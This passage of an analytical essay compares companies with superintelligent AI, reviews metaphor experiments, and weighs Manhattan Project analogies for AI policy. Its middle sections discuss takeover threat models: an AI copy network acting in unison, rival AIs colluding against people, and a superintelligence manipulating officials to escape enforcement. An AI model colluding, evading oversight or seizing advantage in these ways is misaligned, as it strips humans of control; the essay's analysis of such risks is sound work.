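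He is right about the skills, since an AI that couldn't write music might still be dangerous. But counting a company's computers towards its intelligence weakens the reassurance in his title. A company that becomes superintelligent by building a superintelligent AI is no precedent for that AI. He ends the post by saying that we should be concerned if any of these organisations are "mean".

*We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists* makes a more openly reassuring argument about markets. It measures intelligence by the ability to produce goods and services, a measure that would also count a steam engine as intelligent, and finds that people produce more with markets than without them.

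The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used the comparison to attack companies. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is supposed to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang thinks such an AI lacks insight, the ability to notice that one has been carried away by a goal, and that companies lack it too. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes his conclusion that Silicon Valley's capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". In a 2021 interview quoted in Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he similarly said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it.

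Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, draws advice for engineers from the same claim. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a November 2025 talk in which he said that companies, democracies, religions and cultures are all superintelligences, because they can do things that people can't do alone. He wants AI to extend these relationships between people. He argues that an AI cut off from people is dangerous because it doesn't get the feedback that keeps a system stable. One of his examples is kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing in which workers learned enough about the whole process to improve their own part of it. Unlike Benthall's title, Weyl's advice doesn't imply that AI is safe whatever engineers do.

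### Alexander's reply to Chiang

Scott Alexander (2018) replied to Chiang's essay in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* and accepted much of the comparison. He thinks that companies and future AIs could both pursue one thing relentlessly while ignoring most of what people value. For example, everyone at Facebook knows that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this.

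Alexander objects to using the comparison as evidence that fears about AI are absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, for good physical reasons, but it would be silly to conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that nobody will ever build a fusion plant. He also rejects Chiang's suggestion that rich technologists are projecting their own faults onto AI. The worry came from people such as Bostrom, who worked at Oxford, and reached Silicon Valley later. Even if it had started there, the technologists' faults would not be evidence about AI, just as sexual harassment in Hollywood is not evidence about global warming, which many film stars campaign against.

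Some commenters thought Alexander had misread Chiang's essay, which they read as being about capitalism. Chiang could be right that companies are dangerous whether or not AI is. But Chiang also gave a reason to doubt the danger from AI. The idea of superintelligence is so vague that a superintelligence could take almost any form. It might be a kindly genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems nobody else can understand. One commenter answered that if it could take a billion forms, we have no reason to think most of them are safe. That is a good answer, but it gives no reason to think most of them are dangerous either.

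### How companies do on tests of superintelligence

*Corporations vs. superintelligences* takes the claim more literally, comparing companies with a list of abilities that an advanced AI might have. The article appeared on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI safety.

Companies are superhuman at work that can be divided among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. Companies are much less impressive at work that one person has to do alone. In 2010, when the best Go players could still beat any computer, a company the size of Microsoft would have lost to the world champion, because its other employees could have added little to the game of its strongest player.

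Arbital also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. But the game lasted four months, and Kasparov said he had put more effort into it than into any other. Although the voters had advice from several strong young players, hardly any of them could have held out against him for so long alone.

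AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes seven psychology studies that compared groups with individuals on smaller problems. The groups did better in most of them. In a 1932 experiment, groups of four solved logic puzzles much more often than individuals, partly because members rejected one another's wrong suggestions. But in a 1952 study, groups of four were no better than pairs at a game of twenty questions. A 2010 study found that a group's results depended more on how well its members coordinated than on how clever they were. The studies used small groups and short puzzles, so they are only weak evidence about Microsoft.

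Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, used a simple model to explain why adding people helps less and less with strategy. In the model, each person proposes one idea, the quality of the ideas averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the company always picks the best. The chosen idea averages about 125 with 100 people, 132 with 1,000, and 149 with a million.

Miles thinks even this kind of model is too generous to companies, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that an expert commentator thought was a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. If an employee had suggested that move, the managers would probably have rejected it.

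A commenter on AISafety.info's article about companies doubts that this limit is permanent, because many ordinary minds might be organised to emulate a greater one. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but no known company does it.

Another of Arbital's tests is *efficiency*. An agent is efficient, relative to us, if we can't expect to find errors in its beliefs or better ways to reach its goals. Someone playing chess against a modern program should assume that any odd move it makes is a good one, but nobody should assume this about a company's odd decisions. A company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive, because investors had noticed the executive's mistakes long before the board acted. This is good evidence that companies aren't efficient, but an AI could also be inefficient and still be much more capable than any company.

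Arbital finds that companies also do little to improve their own intelligence. Few have even set up internal prediction markets, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. Companies can train employees but can't redesign their brains. Benthall's examples of companies that pay for AI research partly answer this objection, and the answer is stronger now that AI speeds up the work of AI companies, but the AI is the part of those companies that is improving so quickly.

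One commenter on Benthall's post objected that organisations get severely diminishing returns as they grow. Another replied, "Yet they rule the world anyway." The reply is a useful reminder that low marks on such tests do not prove weakness.

Companies also fail the test of speed, since hiring more people doesn't make any individual think faster. They aren't very coherent either, even if philosophers such as List are right to treat them as agents. For example, an executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of being sued personally. Companies sometimes fight to survive, but they also sometimes decline because their managers are lazy, and their staff won't go to "literally any lengths" to save them, as Arbital puts it.

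No company comes close to superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, unless it already has a superintelligent AI. Companies can therefore be called superintelligent only in a much weaker sense of the word.

### Does the argument for AI danger apply to companies?

There is a better version of the reassuring argument, which doesn't require companies to be superintelligent. Katja Grace set it out in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She took a standard argument that AI threatens humanity's existence and replaced the AI with a company:

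1. Companies tend to pursue goals, because doing so is profitable.
2. It is hard to give a company goals that match human values, and a goal such as maximising revenue would be disastrous if the company pursued it without limit.
3. Companies can do far more than individuals, so they will gain power and eventually control the future.

The argument about AI also describes some real problems with companies, but few people expect companies to wipe out humanity, so the argument must be missing something. Grace considers the obvious replies that companies consist of people and that they aren't clever or coherent enough. She answers that anyone who relies on these differences has to build them into the argument about AI.

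Grace is right about this. Anyone who argues that an AI is dangerous because it contains no people, for example, needs to explain what the people in a company prevent it from doing and why nothing else would prevent an AI from doing the same. She still thinks the risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could find disaster overwhelmingly likely.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a short reply to Grace, objects that she chose the wrong institution. The greatest danger should come from the most powerful organisations, which are governments. They have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized enormous power and used it to cause disasters. The reply doesn't claim that this settles the matter, because no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever.

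It also suggests that companies look harmless partly because governments restrain them. Some companies might keep nuclear weapons if the law let them. Companies' good record may therefore mostly show how powerful institutions behave when a more powerful one has authority over them.

### What holds companies back

Arbital argues that companies don't behave like hostile superintelligences partly because they are made up of people. Tobacco companies did terrible harm, but the people in them would probably refuse to take part in a plan that killed them too. Kuipers also relies on a company's members, because he thinks a company can't feel guilt and so has no conscience of its own. He hopes companies will learn to use their employees' sense of right and wrong.

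Tobacco company employees went to work for decades while their products killed customers, which suggests that the people inside an institution prevent only its worst plans, and only if they understand them.

An AI doesn't need human members in the same way. Its developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, which may stop an owner from misusing it, but this training offers less protection if something has gone wrong with the AI itself. Suppose a plan needs 100 participants, each of whom has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, as employees might, the chance that all 100 take part is about 0.6%. If they are copies of one AI that always decide alike, the chance is 95%. Real employees influence one another and real copies sometimes differ, so the real difference is smaller.

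Companies could lose this restraint as well. In 2012 Kuipers imagined a financial company with no human workers or even shareholders. Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* describes a company that mines steel and trades it for mining robots. If another company made the robots from the steel, the two could go on expanding even if nobody wanted what they produced. Alexander admits that the real economy is far more complicated and that he doesn't know whether such a loop could sustain itself. But if AI replaces most employees, the past behaviour of companies will become a poor guide even to future companies. Weyl's advice to keep people involved would preserve this restraint if firms that followed it could compete with firms that didn't.

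A large company is also restrained by competitors of its own size, governments, suppliers and public opinion, none of which reacts more slowly than it does. Miles adds that companies react so slowly that even governments can sometimes keep up with them.

Whether rivals would restrain an AI depends on how many comparable AIs there are. In an example from Arbital, one project is two months ahead of the next. If its AI starts to think 30 times as fast as people, it gets the equivalent of five years of thought before the rival catches up, though slow experiments would reduce what it could do in that time. It might then be strong enough to ignore everyone else. If several AIs stay roughly level, as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now do on Epoch AI's index, the others and the people who use them are better able to restrain any one AI.

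Even then, rivalry might not protect people. AIs with similar training might cooperate against us, as Amodei fears, although Drexler expects collusion between them to be fragile. Rival AIs might also compete in ways that harm everyone else. The English and Dutch East India Companies were rivals in the Banda Islands, but their rivalry did not protect the islanders.

The law restrains companies largely by punishing the people who run them. Arbital gives the example of a company whose managers could have a rival's chief executive murdered. The company might profit, but the managers would go to prison and receive only part of the gain.

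Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, explains why this would be harder with AI. His *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) considers whether AI systems should become legal persons, as companies are. In 2017, the European Parliament asked for a study of "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they caused. Chesterman thinks the parallel with companies fails because courts can trace a company's decisions back to people, whereas even an AI's creators may not understand what it did. An AI would also lack the assets, conscience and mortality that make punishment effective. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which would have no assets to pay damages.

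Some of these problems already exist with companies. Kuipers notes that people can easily create dummy companies to hide who is responsible, and that companies can split and merge in ways that people can't. Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners responsible for what it does. Chesterman would likewise keep AI's makers and users responsible for it, and require them to have enough money to pay for any harm.

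That gives developers a strong reason to be careful, but it restrains the AI only while they can control it. Fines and licences work because the state can enforce them, but Chesterman doubts that it could enforce them against a superintelligence, which might manipulate officials or predict what they would do. This again depends partly on how many superintelligent AIs there are, because police with an equally capable AI might detect a crime that people would miss, if they could trust it.

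### How much the differences prove

Arbital's list of differences is a good answer to the argument that superintelligence must be safe because companies are. Arbital compares this to arguing that a supernova is harmless because something like it has happened before. A past example is reassuring only if the new case shares the features that made the earlier one harmless, and an AI might have no human members, no equal rivals and nobody whom a court could usefully punish.

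But the list doesn't show that an AI would be dangerous. Arbital compares companies with a *paperclip maximizer*, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. One listed difference is that such an AI wants to kill everyone who opposes it. This difference follows from the goal Arbital chose for the AI, so it doesn't show whether real developers would produce an AI like that. Another is that the AI's copies cooperate perfectly, which the experiments with teams of agents give us reason to doubt.

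Grace also questions whether greater intelligence would outweigh other advantages. She points out that the most powerful people are not usually the cleverest, and that AIs might have no property, no votes and few people willing to trust them. Her examples are weak evidence about a superintelligence, since the gap between it and us could be far larger than the gap between any two people. But they do show the need for a separate argument to support Arbital's prediction that an AI would rapidly overcome its lack of resources.

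Some of the differences make an AI easier to control than a company, and a fair list would include them. Developers can pause an AI or question a copy of it while they still control it, but no regulator can do either with Exxon.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* makes a related criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the review, the book's case needs five premises, but the book argues at length for only three and barely defends the other two. One of the three is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. The differences between companies and AI somewhat support that premise, but they don't show what an AI would want.

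## Do these comparisons mislead readers and governments?

People who call companies superintelligent often mean to make AI seem less alarming, while the phrase "country of geniuses" can make it seem more alarming. Either description might change readers' beliefs without giving them new evidence. Psychologists have tested this kind of effect, most thoroughly with a short text about crime.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

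Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an imaginary city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. Students who read about a beast emphasised enforcement, such as more police and harsher penalties, in 74% of their proposed solutions. Those who read about a virus did so in 56% of theirs, and their other solutions emphasised social reforms such as better schools.

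In a second experiment, the two texts differed by a single word and the gap was almost as large, at 71% to 54%. In the first experiment, only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the part of the text that had influenced them, while most pointed to the statistics. The metaphor had no effect on what else people wanted to find out about the city when it appeared in the last sentence, which suggests that it works by affecting how people read what follows.

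*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four follow-up experiments that found no such effect. They included a neutral version that called crime a "problem". In the largest experiment, 1,026 people ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. The average was 1.05 when crime was described as a beast, 1.09 as a virus and 1.10 as a problem. In two of the other experiments, which also measured opinions beforehand, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read.

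Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that people had rated one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch schemes, as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to social reform in 2014. Reclassifying the schemes as social reform produced a gap of about five percentage points in the data from the largest follow-up experiment.

Reclassifying an answer after seeing the results makes it easier to find an effect that isn't there. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a new experiment without the disputed policy, in which 521 people chose between police patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who had read about a beast and 53.4% of those who had read about a virus. That 7.6-point gap is less than half the original one and about a third of the gap between Republicans and Democrats in the new experiment,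 although the 2011 paper had described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between the parties.

Other experiments on political metaphors have also found small effects on average. The effects tend to be larger when a comparison shapes a whole text than when it changes only a few words. An extended thought experiment such as Amodei's might therefore influence readers more than the word "beast" did.

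### Tests of how people describe AI

The closest recent experiment on AI, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tested language that makes a system sound human. It analysed responses from 815 people in the United States, most of whom read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. The humanlike version said, for example, that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other version referred to the mechanisms behind them.

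The researchers asked about matters such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether AI will replace doctors, and whether people could lose control of it. The evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the two versions on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the thirteenth.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had less confidence in safety testing and thought AI was worse for society. Hou and colleagues suggest that the content of a text may matter more than its style. But one of the articles compared AI with nuclear weapons, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from that comparison and how much from the warnings around it.

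An institutional comparison is partly style and partly content. "Country of geniuses" is a figure of speech, but it also implies that there are very many copies of an AI and that they belong together. The result about human-sounding language is therefore weak evidence that institutional comparisons are harmless.

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) spent a year collecting more than 12,000 metaphors that Americans came up with for AI, including "tool", "friend" and "god". Demographic differences and people's use of AI explained 12% of the variation in how much they trusted it, and the metaphors explained another 3%. The survey can't show whether calling AI a friend makes people trust it or people who already trust it are more likely to call it a friend.

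None of these studies tests a comparison between an AI and an institution, and no published experiment appears to do so. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* (2025), an overview of the research, also reports a lack of academic work on the metaphors people use when discussing AI safety.

A simple experiment could test whether the comparison misleads readers. Researchers could give all participants the same facts about the number and speed of an AI's copies, but describe the copies as a country to only half the participants. They could then ask everyone whether the copies have a leader and would act together. If more readers of the "country" version said yes, the comparison would have led them to believe something they had seen no evidence for.

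### How comparisons affect law and policy

A comparison could mislead a government even if it did not affect public opinion, because officials and judges have to decide which existing rules fit a new technology. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists 55 analogies for AI, including brains, bureaucracies and nuclear weapons. Maas argues that analogies can influence what engineers build, which effects researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, which remedies officials consider, and how courts apply the law.

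The influence of comparisons is easiest to see in court. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the generators "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their pictures. Critics answered that a generator is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The choice of comparison matters because copying a picture may infringe copyright, while measuring it probably does not.

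A similar choice arises when governments write new laws. Maas notes that treating AI as a product makes product safety law seem suitable, but that this approach can miss risks that arise during development. That gap would be serious if an AI could do great damage before its developer sold it.

These examples don't show how often an analogy causes a policy. In the early 1950s, for instance, Soviet ideologists rejected the comparison between people and machines, and Maas reports that this steered researchers away from trying to build machines that think. But the rejection was part of a wider campaign against American ideas, so politics strongly influenced which analogy prevailed.

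Governments can also use several analogies at once. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes how China has treated AI as a strategic industry, as infrastructure that needs protection, and as an intermediary that distributes content. Each analogy brings different rules. Using several makes officials less likely to overlook something important that one analogy hides.

The national security adviser in Amodei's thought experiment would probably think of spies, sanctions and armed force. While an AI still runs on a company's computers, a factory inspector's powers to visit the premises and order a halt to production may suit it better.

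### A Manhattan Project for AI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had started an investment firm focused on advanced AI, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would take charge of developing superintelligence. He expects frightening demonstrations to convince Washington that AI is a decisive military technology. Congress would then spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, the leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expects this effort, which he calls "The Project", to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

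Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". But he also writes that "we will need the government" and that The Project is the only sane option. A reader who believes his forecast is therefore likely to accept his recommendation too.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at all cognitive work. The commission also wanted the government to be able to offer multi-year contracts to leading AI, cloud and datacentre companies.

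Comparing an AI with the Manhattan Project can lead to this recommendation in four steps:

1. An advanced AI could achieve as much as the Manhattan Project did.
2. It would therefore matter as much to national security as the atomic bomb.
3. The United States got the bomb by setting up the Manhattan Project.
4. So it should get advanced AI by setting up a similar project.

The first step uses the Manhattan Project to measure what an AI could do, while the fourth uses it as a model for how to build one. Someone could accept the first three steps and still reject the fourth, because an AI's abilities don't determine who should develop it. By Hesse's standard, anyone making the argument also has to identify why the bomb needed a government project and show that the same reason applies to AI. In 1942 no company had a commercial reason to build enormous plants for making bomb material, but AI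 companies already have customers, investors and very large datacentres.

Aschenbrenner gives other reasons that depend less on history. He argues that private companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies, that competition will tempt them to neglect safety, and that no chief executive should command something powerful enough to overthrow the government. These are serious arguments, though he admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent.

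The history of the bomb weakens his argument about spies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One of them, by the philosopher Toby Ord, documents how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concludes that key ideas would leak from an AI project with similar protection, leaving rivals close behind.

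Another objection is that most strategic technologies were developed without anything like the Manhattan Project. The American government supported microchips and the early internet through contracts and grants to many firms and universities. Aschenbrenner himself mentions the B-29 bomber, which Boeing developed for the military and which cost more than the Manhattan Project. He suggests that the government's relationship with AI companies might resemble its relationship with Boeing. If it does, the Manhattan Project is a poor model for what he predicts.

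A defender could reply that superintelligence might change the military balance within months, which microchips did not threaten to do. This is fair, but it makes the case for a project depend on a forecast of how suddenly AI will become decisive, and we cannot judge from the history of the bomb whether that forecast is right.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rejected a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that such a project assumes China would accept a lasting American advantage instead of acting to prevent it. Germany and Japan knew too little about the original project to sabotage it, but China could find a giant datacentre by satellite.

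They propose a different nuclear analogy instead, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Hatz explains is an adaptation of the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Each country would hold back from trying to dominate the others with superintelligence, because its rivals could attack the datacentres and other infrastructure it needs. One weakness of this analogy is that a country can usually tell when it has suffered a nuclear attack, but it may be much harder to judge when a rival's AI project has become dangerous enough to sabotage.

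Hatz defends comparing AI to nuclear weapons, despite their many differences, because the comparisons supply concepts for thinking about rivalry, make bold proposals seem worth discussing, and offer warnings. One warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. It failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that locked in one country's lead might fail for the same reason.

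Hatz is right that scholars can learn from the differences as well as the similarities. But officials who hear only the words "Manhattan Project" get none of this detail, and the words can fit very different policies. In November 2025, President Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission likened the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The mission is meant to speed up science by giving researchers AI tools and government data, which is a much more modest aim than taking charge of superintelligence.

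### Who benefits from the comparisons?

AI companies may benefit from grand descriptions of what they are building, because a government project could bring them money and electricity. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) makes a broader version of this charge about two 2024 essays, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Barkett finds the same four moves in both. Each writer denies being a prophet but prophesies anyway, and presents powerful AI as the next stage of history. Each admits some risks within a mainly hopeful story, and makes companies like his own seem essential without presenting them as businesses. Rival companies have good reason to sound different, so Barkett thinks the similarity comes partly from the position they share. In Barkett's view, this hides other possible futures, such as slower development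 or development under different institutions.

This reading of the essays is plausible, but Barkett acknowledges that it doesn't show whether they persuade anyone. The charge is also hard to disprove, because admitting that AI is dangerous is one of the four moves, and denying it would make executives look even more self-interested.

A claim that benefits a company may still be true, and a company's incentives can conflict. Amodei's later comparison of AI with a hostile country might attract defence contracts, but it might also lead to strict regulation or a government takeover.

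Officials may find such claims hard to resist because they lack their own vocabulary. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that regulators pick up words such as "reasoning" and "deciding" partly from companies' marketing, and that insisting on more precise terms is a disadvantage when everyone else uses the familiar ones. Officials could adopt "country of geniuses" in the same way. They would also need a way to check the numbers behind the phrase, but much of the evidence about how many copies a company can run, and how well they work, belongs to the company.

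The best defence of these comparisons is that officials need a familiar scale to understand a risk that is new to them. For example, a figure of fifty million AI copies may mean little to them until they learn that it is larger than the population of Spain.

People also look for familiar cases even when no one suggests one. An article published by the Rockefeller Foundation describes how President Johnson's advisers, debating Vietnam in 1965, argued largely over analogies. Some thought of Munich in 1938, when Britain and France gave in to Hitler, and concluded that America had to fight. George Ball, a senior official who opposed sending more troops, pointed to France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954, but Johnson sent them.

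Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) cautions against all such comparisons, including the reassuring claim that AI is nothing new because it is just like some earlier invention. It argues that modern AI is fundamentally new and too poorly understood for confident analogies. That is a good reason to distrust any single comparison, but officials who have to act before anyone understands AI well will probably use one anyway.

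Readers need a familiar scale, which justifies saying "more people than Spain" but not treating the AI as a foreign power. In 1965 Johnson at least heard an opposing analogy. Officials who hear AI compared only with hostile countries and secret weapons projects may never ask whether inspecting a company's datacentres would be enough.
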